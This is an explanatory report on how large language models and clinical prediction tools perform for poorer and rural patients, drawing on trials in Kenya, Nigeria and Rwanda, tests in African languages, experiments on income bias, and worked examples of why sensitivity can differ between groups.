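A large language model (LLM), trained on large amounts of text, can answer questions on almost any subject in ordinary language. A clinic can use one without an X-ray machine. A health worker can describe a patient to it and ask for a second opinion, and a patient with a phone can ask it questions directly.

Researchers have tested LLMs with health workers in Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. None of these studies reports results by patients' wealth or compares rural patients with urban ones, so how well their findings apply to a village clinic depends on how similar it is to the clinics studied.

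### Sixteen clinics in Kenya

Penda Health runs private primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, treat most patients there, as they do in much of Kenya. In January 2025 Penda added a tool called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, to its electronic records. It checks the notes each time the clinician finishes a key field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and a red alert stays on screen until the clinician acknowledges it.

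*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics after Penda had given the tool to half of its clinicians. Independent doctors who rated the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that about 35% of visits without the tool had a diagnostic error and about 55% had a treatment error, which means that many errors remained even with the tool.

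The patients' own reports were less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All but one of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, so the tool needed a more independent test.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a generative AI decision support tool at 16 Penda clinics. The research team included some Penda staff. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. It failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it.

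After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio for failure was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the tool, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it. The two results can differ because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at the Pipeline clinic the figures were 90 and 585. If the clinics with many tool users also had sicker patients, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The trial's best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from thirteen fewer to one more, so the tool may have helped a little, but a large benefit is unlikely.

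The notes improved with the tool. Among 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Experts also reviewed the advice behind 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of it safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. The model cost about four US cents per patient, less than the 15 cents that patients with the tool saved on antibiotics.

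Neither study reports patients' incomes. Agweyu and colleagues describe patients by age, sex, diagnosis and clinic. They excluded people they could not contact afterwards, which probably left out some patients without a phone. But several clinics are in low-income parts of Nairobi, such as Kawangware and Kangemi, so many patients were probably poor by the city's standards. The results for individual clinics are therefore an indirect test of fairness. The tool's estimated effect was favourable at 14 of the 16 clinics and varied little between clinics. However, the 196 treatment failures average only about 12 per clinic, too few to show whether the tool helped less in poorer neighbourhoods.

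The results are harder to apply to rural areas. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might help more in clinics with fewer resources, because Penda's care was already relatively good, which left less room for improvement. Penda audits its clinicians regularly, and a simpler system of reminders had helped raise its adherence to treatment guidelines from 40% to over 90% before it used any LLM.

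A weaker clinic has more errors to correct, but it may lack the electronic records and internet connection that AI Consult needs. Korom and colleagues found that the tool had a larger effect once Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use it, and a lone nurse in a public clinic may have no manager to do that. GPT-4o is several generations old, and a newer model might give better advice.

### Two clinics in Nigeria

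*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) was designed to distinguish better care from better note-writing. The study took place at two private clinics in the city of Kano, with 21 community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma and often staff public clinics in rural Nigeria. Each worker examined a patient, wrote a care plan, read an LLM's comments on it and wrote a revised plan. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both plans without being told which one was written with the LLM's help.

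The 660 patients took part between January and May 2025. The workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the comments, and reported that the LLM had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits.

The doctors saw almost no improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the rate was 0.9 percentage points lower after revision, well within the range of chance. The revised plans left out a needed medicine slightly less often (down 2.5 points from 38%) but included more tests that the doctors thought were of little use.

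Abaluck and colleagues then asked academic doctors, who had never met the patients, to judge the plans for 59 patients from the written notes. The researchers chose these patients because the clinic doctors had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans.

| Judgement on the same 59 patients | Academic doctors, from notes | Clinic doctors, who saw the patient |
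|---|---|---|
| Original plans with any error | 63% | 93% |
| Change after LLM comments | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Original plans risking long-term harm | 20% | 47% |
| Change after LLM comments | −8.4 points | −6.5 points |

The academic doctors saw a clear improvement on both measures, while neither change in the clinic doctors' ratings was statistically significant. The two groups' estimates differ widely for errors but only slightly for long-term harm, where the clinic doctors' estimate is less precise. Even so, the difference is a reason for caution about the Kenyan findings on notes, which also came from experts reading records.

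Laboratory tests showed that only 2.6% of the patients in this part of the study had malaria, but the workers ordered a malaria test for 54% of them before the LLM's comments and 50% after. The comments also raised the share of patients with a planned anaemia test from 9.1% to 14.5%, but nearly all the extra tests were for people who did not have anaemia. About 11% of patients had anaemia, and the workers' plans missed almost all of them both before and after the comments, while the clinic doctors missed just as many.

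Abaluck and colleagues report the patients' age, sex, clinic and how ill they were, but not their income or where they lived. Most were women, and 72% were aged 15 to 45. The clinics were better staffed than typical public ones, and staff at the community clinic could reach a doctor by video or phone at any time.

The workers resemble rural health staff more closely than Penda's clinical officers do. The LLM made 3.75 recommendations per patient on average, and the workers followed about a third of them. They were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. They were therefore poor at screening out bad advice, which matters in a village clinic with no doctor.

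When the researchers gave the LLM the doctor's record of the symptoms instead of the worker's, its comments improved, but they closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the doctors'. If the problem were only that workers collected too little information, the improvement should have been larger.

### Village questions in Rwanda

The Rwandan study is the closest to rural care, although it treated no patients. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) worked with 101 community health workers in four districts outside the capital. These workers have little formal clinical training and are often the first people sick villagers see. Using smartphones provided by the study, they recorded 7,143 spoken questions in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, about the kinds of cases they meet. After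 nurses removed unclear or incomplete questions, 5,609 remained.

Rwandan general practitioners and senior nurses answered questions, as did five LLMs. Six senior doctors then rated the answers to about 500 of the questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as accuracy, possible harm and knowledge of local conditions. In English, Google's Gemini-2 averaged 4.56 and GPT-4o 4.53. Gemini-2 scored 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners on average.

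For 105 of the questions, the whole exchange took place in Kinyarwanda. One model, Meditron, gave unusable answers. The other four scored 0.15 points lower on average than they had in English, but still higher than the Rwandan clinicians. The English and Kinyarwanda scores come from different questions, so a small part of the drop could reflect harder questions. An answer cost 0.44 US cents in Kinyarwanda and 0.35 in English, because the models break Kinyarwanda text into more pieces and providers charge by the piece.

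These scores are probably better than a health worker would get in practice. Nurses had discarded 21% of the questions, and linguists had corrected every computer transcript of the recordings. In a village, the LLM would also receive the incomplete questions and uncorrected transcripts. The raters also seemed to prefer the LLMs' long, structured answers to the clinicians' brief ones, but a longer answer is not always more useful to someone with a sick child.

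The study does not report scores by district or by the patient's wealth. Nobody acted on the advice, so the study can't show whether it would make villagers healthier. The protocol *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* describes a follow-up study designed to observe LLMs with Rwandan health workers in the field. Those workers now follow a fixed national decision tree. By December 2024, 1,500 of the country's roughly 60,000 community health workers had the decision tree in a smartphone app.

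### Medical questions in African languages

Language matters for fairness because people with little schooling, who are more often poor and rural, are less likely to speak English or French. The Rwandan study found that language models did only slightly worse in Kinyarwanda, but Kinyarwanda has advantages that many other languages lack, including a local company that builds language software for it.

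The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compares LLMs on seven general tasks, such as answering questions about a text and solving mathematics problems. Every model did better in English than it did on average across 14 African languages. Translating into African languages was especially hard for the models.

*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest medical test, which gave 56 LLMs medical exam questions and similar tasks in 12 languages, including Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, answered 77% correctly across all 12 languages. Nearly every model did markedly worse in the four African languages than in the questions' original language.

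Translation may explain part of the English advantage, since most of the questions were originally in English. When the originals were in Spanish, the gaps between widely used languages were much smaller. The African languages lagged in both cases, so translation alone doesn't seem to explain their gap. The main comparison shows which gaps were statistically significant, not how large they were. Each test had about 1,600 answers on average, so a gap of three or four points could be significant.

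Exam questions also differ from what patients ask, so Yang and colleagues tested the models on 30 health conversations in six languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, that were more realistic. The gaps persisted, though 30 conversations are too few to measure them precisely. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have smaller gaps.

### Understanding what patients say

Software that answers spoken questions must first turn the speech into text. Researchers usually measure transcription mistakes by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If a mother says "the baby has had a fever for three days now" and the software writes "the baby has had a fever for thirty days", it has made two errors in ten words, a rate of 20%. Leaving out "now" is harmless, but writing "thirty" instead of "three" could change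 the advice.

*AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested five systems on unscripted speech in African languages. The table gives the word error rates of Sahara-v2, which did best on average, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

| Language | Sahara-v2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 7% | 17% |
| Swahili | 7% | 8% |
| Sesotho | 20% | 35% |
| Yoruba | 27% | 30% |
| Hausa | 28% | 27% |
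| Akan | 31% | 46% |
| Fulani | 35% | 73% |
| Average of 14 languages | 24% | 32% |

The differences between African languages are larger than the difference between the two systems' averages. Both systems are fairly usable in Swahili but much worse in Fulani, whose speakers may well come from herding families. The Fulani figures are uncertain because the test included only 46 Fulani sentences.

Sahara-v2 comes from Intron Health, which employs all three researchers. They listened to the recordings on which their best-performing model made unusually many errors and removed the faulty ones, keeping about 90% of the recordings in two of the main datasets. This filtering may have been reasonable, but it could make the error rates look lower than those users would experience.

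Sahara-v2 had an error rate of 16% on sentences about health, and Gemini 3 Flash had an error rate of 30%, both close to their rates for general speech. These figures are unreliable because an LLM sorted the sentences by topic, and when people checked a sample, only 42% of its labels were right.

Results are much worse in a Ghanaian test that used recordings about adolescent and sexual health. *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health* (Moore, Asare and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems on 50 recordings in each of Twi, Dagbani and Ewe. Systems built for each language got 56% to 64% of words wrong. Gemma 4, a general model from Google, got 93% to 98% wrong. Much of the available training speech in these languages is Bible readings, which contain few of the words teenagers need to ask about contraception or infections.

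In *AfriVox-v2*, by contrast, Sahara-v2 got only 10% of words wrong in Twi health speech. The two tests used different software and recordings, and both had small samples for Twi, so the true error rate for a Ghanaian teenager could be anywhere between the two results. A clinic would need to test software on recordings of its own patients before choosing it.

Word error rates can also exaggerate the problem. In Yoruba, the pitch of a syllable can change a word's meaning, and one wrong tone makes the whole word count as an error. Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026), in *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, measured a word error rate of 79% in Yoruba but found only 31% of characters wrong. An LLM might recover the meaning from the rest of the sentence, but it would have more trouble with a drug name or a dose. In the test by Awobade and colleagues, sentences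 containing names or numbers had higher error rates than average health speech.

Speaking English doesn't fully solve the problem. Awobade and colleagues report that systems with error rates below 5% on standard English tests make five to ten times as many errors on African-accented English.

### Patients who ask directly

Few studies have followed African patients who ask an LLM their own questions. Moore and colleagues tested KasaHealth, an app that answers spoken questions about sexual and reproductive health in Twi, Dagbani and Ewe. Fifty people tried it over five days in May 2026, and 92% said they would recommend it. Users rated 26 health answers and gave all of them a thumbs-up.

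A thumbs-up shows only that the user liked the answer, and the Nigerian health workers also liked advice that did little to improve their care plans. Only one of the 26 ratings was for an answer in Ewe. Users rated the app's translations separately and gave Ewe 16 negative ratings and one positive. The study reports the users' sex but not their income, their schooling or whether they lived in a village, and it did not track their health.

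### Changing only the patient's income

Even when an LLM interprets a patient's words correctly, its advice may change if the patient mentions being poor. Researchers can test this by giving an LLM the same case several times and changing only the description of the patient. Any consistent difference in the advice must then come from the description.

The largest such experiment tested nine LLMs on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 versions of the patient, and collected 1.7 million answers. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients and no further testing more often for low-income patients, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a summary from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group whose researchers led the work. The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that these patterns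 held after correction for the large number of comparisons.

An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), gives the size of the effects for 500 cases. The models scored each case for how much testing it needed. Describing the patient as high-income raised this score by 7.4% in Qwen-2-72B and by 3.5% in the smaller Qwen-2-7B. Only four of the nine models showed a significant difference in testing between groups. Averaged over all the patient descriptions, the shift in testing was between 0.3% and 1.2%, depending on the model.

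Housing had a much larger effect. The models recommended a mental health assessment 41% more often for homeless patients than for patients with no description. Two doctors reviewed cases in which most of the models had added an assessment when the description changed, and found no medical reason for it. Some models also recommended hospital admission more often for homeless patients, which is easier to defend because a person with nowhere to recover may need a hospital bed.

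This experiment shows that the advice changed, but not which version was right for each patient. The extra scans for richer patients may have been unnecessary, in which case poorer patients lost nothing. But if the scans were useful, the pattern would add to a disadvantage poorer patients already face.

*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten LLMs' associations with poorer patients to their decisions about them. In one task, the model had to assign words such as "compliant" and "non-compliant" to one of two groups, for example insured and uninsured patients. A score of 0 means no pattern, and 1 means that every word went to the group it is stereotypically linked with. A model that gave four of five good words to insured patients and four of five bad words to uninsured ones would score 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The average score for socio-economic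 status, which covered education, insurance and occupation, was 0.56.

In the other task, the model wrote short profiles of two patients and chose which fitted a good description and which a bad one. Here the score for socio-economic status was 0.12, the lowest of the six categories in the study. This means that about 56% of choices followed the stereotype, compared with 50% if there were no bias. For insurance, GPT-4o scored −0.16, so it favoured the uninsured patient in about 58% of choices.

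These results contradict the claim in the paper's discussion that bias about poverty carried over directly into decisions. They suggest that a test of word associations can greatly overstate how unfairly a model will treat poorer patients. The decision task is also artificial, because it forces a choice between two people, whereas a real clinic would treat both.

Models trained in China showed a less consistent pattern. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested three of them on 19 cases, varying the patient's sex, ethnicity, schooling, income and insurance to produce 45,600 answers. Changing income significantly altered the rank of the correct diagnosis in five cases, and changing insurance did so in two. Overall, the changes did not consistently favour one group, but the models referred low-income and uninsured patients to other hospitals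 more often. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a possible refusal to treat them.

None of these experiments varied whether the patient lived in a town or a village. Researchers could do so by adding a line to the same cases, such as "lives four hours from the nearest hospital". The best advice might then differ, since a doctor may want to treat such a patient at once rather than ask them to come back. A fair test would therefore need doctors to decide the right answer for each version.

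## Why would a model work less well for poorer people?

A model can be less accurate for poorer patients for several reasons, and each needs a different fix. More records from poor patients would help if the model had learned from too few of them, but wouldn't help with illnesses that no doctor diagnosed. Several of these problems can occur at once, and an ordinary accuracy test can't detect all of them.

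### Thinner records

Most models treat a patient as not having a disease if the diagnosis is missing from their medical record, and developers often fill in a typical value for a missing test result. A sick person who seldom sees a doctor therefore tends to look healthier than they are. Suppose a model adds one point for each of four recorded conditions and flags anyone with at least three points. Two women each have three of the conditions. One sees a doctor every few months, and her record lists all three. The other has seen one twice in five years, and her record lists only two, so the model doesn't flag her.

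The best evidence comes from the All of Us programme, which asks its American volunteers about their health and links the answers to their medical records. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) uses the answers of 134,513 people to check their records. In the previous year, 43% had trouble affording care and 35% delayed it. Among people who reported high blood pressure, the diagnosis was missing from the records of 47% of those with such access problems and 41% of the others. Missing diagnoses were significantly more common among people with access problems for 29 of 37 conditions. These differences are small compared with how incomplete the records were overall. In both groups, more than half of the reported cases of depression were missing.

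Zink and colleagues then built a model to predict who would be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes within two years. Its AUC did not differ significantly between the groups. But at the chosen threshold, its sensitivity was 66% for people without access problems, 58% for those who had trouble affording care and 57% for those who had delayed it. Adding patients' own reports of their conditions raised sensitivity for those who had trouble affording care from 58% to 69% and nearly closed the gap, as one would expect if missing information had caused it.

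The paper gives margins of less than one point for these sensitivities, which is hard to believe because only about 312 of the 52,046 people in this test (0.6%) developed diabetes. Even if half of them had access problems, the margin on the difference would be about ±11 points, so chance could explain the gap. The outcome was also a recorded diagnosis, and people who put off seeing a doctor may have had undiagnosed diabetes.

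When a group's records are incomplete, a model typically gives its members lower risk scores but still ranks them about as well. The AUC therefore stays about the same, while sensitivity falls, specificity rises a little, and predicted risks are too low. Comparing patients with equally complete records would test this explanation, but the Minnesota asthma study did not do so.

A model can also learn from gaps in patients' records. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, points out that rural clinics may record fewer scans even when patients need them as much. In a city hospital, few scans may mean that doctors saw no cause for worry. A model that learns this pattern will also lower its risk estimate for a woman whose district has no scanner, although her lack of scans has nothing to do with her health. Discarding incomplete records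 doesn't solve the problem, because it would exclude poorer patients more often. *Equiflow* notes that people with less money more often spread their care over several facilities, so each one holds only part of their history.

### Illness recorded as health

To train a model, developers need the right answer, called the label, for each past patient. The label is often a diagnosis or a positive test, and developers commonly count everyone without one as healthy. If poorer people get fewer tests, more of those who are ill will be labeled healthy.

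India's 2019–2021 National Family Health Survey shows how large the effect could be. Interviewers measured the blood sugar of 1.8 million people and asked whether a health worker had ever told them it was high. *Socioeconomic inequality in awareness, treatment and control of diabetes* (Maiti, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) counted people as having diabetes if they had a high reading, had been diagnosed or took diabetes medicine. Multiplying the paper's first two results gives the share of each group that a model trained on diagnoses would count as diabetic.

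| Group | Has diabetes | Diagnosed, among those with diabetes | Diagnosed, among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 13.1% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Richest fifth | 18.8% | 37.3% | 7.0% |
| Rural | 14.9% | 23.9% | 3.6% |
| Urban | 18.5% | 33.7% | 6.2% |

Diabetes as measured by the survey was 1.4 times as common in the richest fifth as in the poorest, while diagnosed diabetes was 3.8 times as common. A model trained on the diagnoses would understate risk by a factor of about seven for the poorest fifth and a little under three for the richest.

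The true gap may be smaller, because some of the "undiagnosed" people probably did not have diabetes. The survey counted anyone with a single reading above 140 mg/dL as having diabetes, a lower bar than doctors use, and its overall figure of 16.1% is well above the 9–10% in other national estimates. *Prevalence and factors associated with pre-diabetes and diabetes mellitus in Kenya* reports a difference in the same direction from a national survey. Among people with diabetes, 17.8% of the poorest and 52.9% of the richest knew they had it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

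For some illnesses, relying on diagnoses reverses the apparent relationship between wealth and disease. Vellakkal, Millett and colleagues (2014), in *Are estimates of socioeconomic inequalities in chronic disease artefactually narrowed*, used interviews and measurements from 42,464 adults in six countries. Their concentration index runs from −1, when an illness occurs only among the poorest, to +1, when it occurs only among the richest. In Ghana, the index for angina (chest pain from heart disease) was +0.04 by reported diagnosis and −0.21 by symptoms. For high blood pressure, it was +0.29 by diagnosis and +0.03 by measurement. Angina and depression showed similar reversals in India and China, but asthma and other lung disease did not fit the pattern. A model trained on Ghanaian angina diagnoses would associate poverty with a slightly lower risk of angina, although poorer people get it more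 often.

Wrong labels do not always make a model rank one group worse than another. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines when they do, in a simplified setting where tests are always right and doctors test people whose apparent risk is above a cut-off. If two groups have the same mix of characteristics and the same link between characteristics and illness, testing one group less produces no gap, because both get the same flawed model. If their characteristics differ, there is still no gap when the less-tested group is at lower risk. A gap can appear when the higher-risk group gets fewer tests, as is often the case for poor people and tuberculosis. A low score can then discourage a doctor from ordering a test, and the missing result becomes another "healthy" label for the next model.

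This problem is hard to spot because the test data have the same fault as the training data. Suppose 14 of 100 poor people with diabetes have been diagnosed, and a model flags 12 of those 14 and 20 of the other 86. An evaluation based on records would count the 20 as false alarms and report a sensitivity of 86%, but the true sensitivity is 32%. The only reliable check is to test a random sample of people, including those with low scores and no diagnosis. Household surveys that measure every child's haemoglobin do this, which is a good reason to trust their labels more than a hospital's.

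### Predicting cost instead of illness

A label can be accurate but still measure the wrong thing. The best-known case is software that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, and the scores that one widely used product had given them.

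Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score. These differences arose even though the software did not use race.

The developers had trained the software to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, assuming that sicker people cost more. It did this well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

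The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of Black patients in the automatic group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This much-quoted result assumes that someone already knows how ill everyone is. The researchers' comparison of three new models, trained on the same data with different labels, is a more realistic guide.

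| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% of scores |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Doctors corrected little of the bias. They saw the scores of patients in the top 45% and could enrol them, and 19.2% of those they enrolled were Black. If they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, 18.3% would have been Black.

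After the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the test on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost label with one that combined cost and health, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper appeared in October 2019, the researchers were working unpaid with the company and hoped to include the change in a later version of the product.

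The study compared races rather than income groups, and all the patients had insurance. It offers poverty as one explanation for the lower spending, since poor patients struggle with transport, child care and time off work even when insured, but it also discusses mistrust and discrimination. The same error could easily arise with wealth. In a country where patients pay for care at each visit, a model trained to predict visits, admissions or insurance claims would partly predict who can afford care. Researchers can detect this error by comparing the health of patients with the same score, using a measure that does not depend on how much care they have had.

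### Where the training data come from

Training reduces a model's total error across all records, so the model may fit a group badly if that group supplies only 2% of them. This imbalance does harm only if the link between the data and the disease differs between groups. In the Pune experiment, training on fewer patients from the poorer group did little harm, probably because the same symptoms meant much the same in both groups.

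Poor countries supply very little of the data. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 458 tasks from medical image analysis competitions, whose datasets other researchers often reuse. Of these tasks, 70% used images from the United States and 1.0% used images from Africa. North America was represented at about 16 times its share of the world's population, and Africa at a tenth of its share.

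*From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites a review of 7,314 clinical AI studies in which 71% of the datasets came from ten high-income countries and 41% from the United States alone. *State of abdominal CT datasets* reports that about 75% of public collections of abdominal CT scans come from the United States, Canada and Europe.

Few researchers check the finished tools on poorer patients either. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies of AI already in clinical use. High-income countries supplied 62.2% of the patient groups, upper-middle-income countries 32.9%, lower-middle-income countries 4.9%, and low-income countries none. Within the two largest contributors, China and the United States, patients also came mostly from wealthier regions or cities.

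AI was 82.9% accurate on average when its developers and patients were in the same place, and 74.1% accurate when they were in different places. Doctors' accuracy was about the same in both situations, at 77.3% and 76.3%. The averages come from different tools and diseases, so the nine-point drop is only a rough guide to how much accuracy one tool would lose if it were used in a new place.

A starker example is Face2Gene, a program that recognises Down syndrome from photographs of faces. Xu and colleagues report that it was 80% accurate for white patients and 37% for African patients. The relevant difference between these groups is appearance rather than wealth. Under-representation of poor people within one country is harder to demonstrate, because few datasets record who is poor. Researchers can test for it by retraining the model with more data from the missing group and checking whether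 the gap in accuracy shrinks. If it does not, the gap has another cause.

### Possessions that few villagers own

A model can work less well for poorer people even when its training data includes plenty of them, with complete records and correct labels, because its predictors may not distinguish one poor person from another. Many health models use household possessions as predictors, and a possession helps to tell people in a group apart only if some of them have it and others don't.

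For a yes-or-no predictor such as radio ownership, the AUC for telling two groups apart is 1/2 + (p − q)/2, where p and q are the shares of each group that own a radio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of better-off households and 20% of worse-off ones own a radio in a town, compared with 6% and 2% in a remote village. Better-off households are three times as likely to own one in both places. But the AUC is 0.70 in the town and 0.52 in the village, hardly better than guessing, because nearly everyone in the village gives the same answer. A question about tiled roofs would also do little to tell the groups apart in a village where almost every roof is thatch.

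When predictors are weak, a model's estimates also cluster near the average. This effect, called regression toward the mean, matters most when the estimate sets a price.

The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. The Nigerian model of child development worked best in the two richest fifths, possibly because signs such as children's books were rare in most poor homes, but nobody tested this explanation. The designers of the DHS wealth index acknowledged a similar problem when they added farm animals and land to the rural version. Developers can check for the problem by training a separate model on poor households alone. If it does no better, they need different questions, because more answers to the same ones won't help.

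Predictors can also favour poorer people, as a past diagnosis of asthma may have done in the Philadelphia obesity models.

### Different thermometers, different patients

A model can be accurate where it was developed but fail elsewhere because the equipment, patients or routines are different. In *Mitigating Machine Learning Bias Between High Income and Low-Middle Income Countries*, Yang, Clifton and colleagues (2024) trained models to detect COVID-19 from vital signs and blood tests, using data from four British hospital groups and an infectious-disease hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, Vietnam. The Vietnamese hospital supplied 2.6% of the training records.

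Yang, Clifton and colleagues compared each measurement between hospitals with a statistic that is 0 when two sets of values have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap at all. Between the Vietnamese hospital and each British site, the statistic was between 0.64 and 0.80 for breathing rate and temperature, and below 0.5 for every other measurement. It was also below 0.5 for every comparison between British sites. The team suggests that temperatures differed because the Vietnamese hospital used non-digital thermometers under the arm, and that breathing rates differed because busy staff may have counted breaths carefully only when a patient looked unwell. The Vietnamese hospital also did not routinely run several of the blood tests that British hospitals did, so the shared model could not use them.

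Removing temperature from a neural network's inputs raised its AUC in Vietnam from 0.72 to 0.77, which suggests that the difference in temperature readings had made its predictions worse. Removing breathing rate lowered the AUC to 0.69, even though breathing rate readings had also shifted, so a difference in readings does not by itself show that a measurement harms predictions. A model built from decision trees reached an AUC of 0.84 in Vietnam with every measurement included.

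The comparison also mixes national income with severity of illness, because the British data came from emergency departments and the Vietnamese data from intensive care. Studies within Africa have similar complications. *Do Medical Foundation Models Generalize on the African Brain?* (2026) notes that models trained on standard collections of brain scans often do worse on scans from sub-Saharan Africa, but the African scans also vary in quality and in how staff took them, so differences in scanning may matter as much as differences between patients.

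Changed conditions affect everyone at the new site, rich and poor, whereas sparse records or missed diagnoses can make a model work less well for some patients than for others at the same clinic. Before using a model, a clinic can check for changed conditions by comparing its own readings with those in the training data and then testing the model on its own patients. Testing matters because a threshold may not carry over to a new site, as happened with the tuberculosis software in South Africa.

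### Equal ranking, unequal sensitivity

Sensitivity can differ between groups even when the data are perfect and the model ranks both groups equally well. Suppose that, in both rich and poor people, a blood marker follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), in those who are healthy and N(1.2,1) in those who are sick. The AUC is then Φ(1.2/√2) = 0.80 in both groups, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

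Now suppose that the condition, like overweight in India, is more common among richer people, and that 25% of poorer people and 60% of richer people have it. For a person with marker value x in a group with base rate π, Bayes' rule gives the odds of illness:

odds = π/(1 − π) × exp(1.2x − 0.72)

The first part is the odds before anyone measures the marker. The second is the height of the sick people's curve at x divided by the height of the healthy people's curve. If the clinic flags anyone whose risk is at least 50%, it flags people whose odds are at least 1, which means a marker value of at least

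x* = 0.6 − ln(π/(1 − π))/1.2

This cut-off, x*, is 1.52 in the poorer group and 0.26 in the richer one. Sensitivity is 1 − Φ(x* − 1.2), and specificity is Φ(x*).

| Per 1,000 people | Poorer group | Richer group |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 25% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Specificity | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Sick people flagged | 94 | 496 |
| Sick people missed | 156 | 104 |
| Healthy people flagged | 49 | 159 |

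The predicted risks are correct for everyone, and the model is no worse for the poorer group. That group has a lower base rate, so a poorer person needs stronger evidence to reach a 50% risk. If the poorer group had the higher base rate, as is often the case with tuberculosis, the model would miss a larger share of the richer patients who have the disease. Unequal sensitivity alone is therefore weak evidence that a model is faulty.

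The 156 missed people are still ill, however. The clinic could raise sensitivity in the poorer group to 0.83 by flagging anyone there with a risk of about 18% or more. It would find 112 more sick people per 1,000 and raise about 249 more false alarms, a little over two for each extra patient found. That is probably worthwhile if the test is cheap and the disease is treatable, and it suggests that the 50% threshold was too high.

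Thin records, like a lower base rate, can lead to equal AUCs but lower sensitivity among poorer patients. Calibration helps to tell the two causes apart, because predicted risks are too low when records are thin but match actual outcomes when the base rate is lower. This check works only if the labels are right, since missed diagnoses would make risks that are too low look correct.

The COVID-19 study shows the effect of a high base rate, though not in isolation. At the Vietnamese hospital, 74.7% of patients had the disease, compared with 4% to 12% at the British sites. The decision-tree model's AUC in Vietnam was only slightly below its British range of 0.86 to 0.91, but it correctly identified 99% of the Vietnamese patients with COVID-19 and just 16% of those without it. The patients without COVID-19 were also in intensive care with other serious infections, which would have raised their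 scores.

### Why calibration and equalized odds conflict

The clinic in the example might ask for a model that is calibrated in each group and also has equal sensitivity and specificity across groups. Xu and colleagues cite a theorem by Kleinberg and others showing that, in general, no such model exists when base rates differ.

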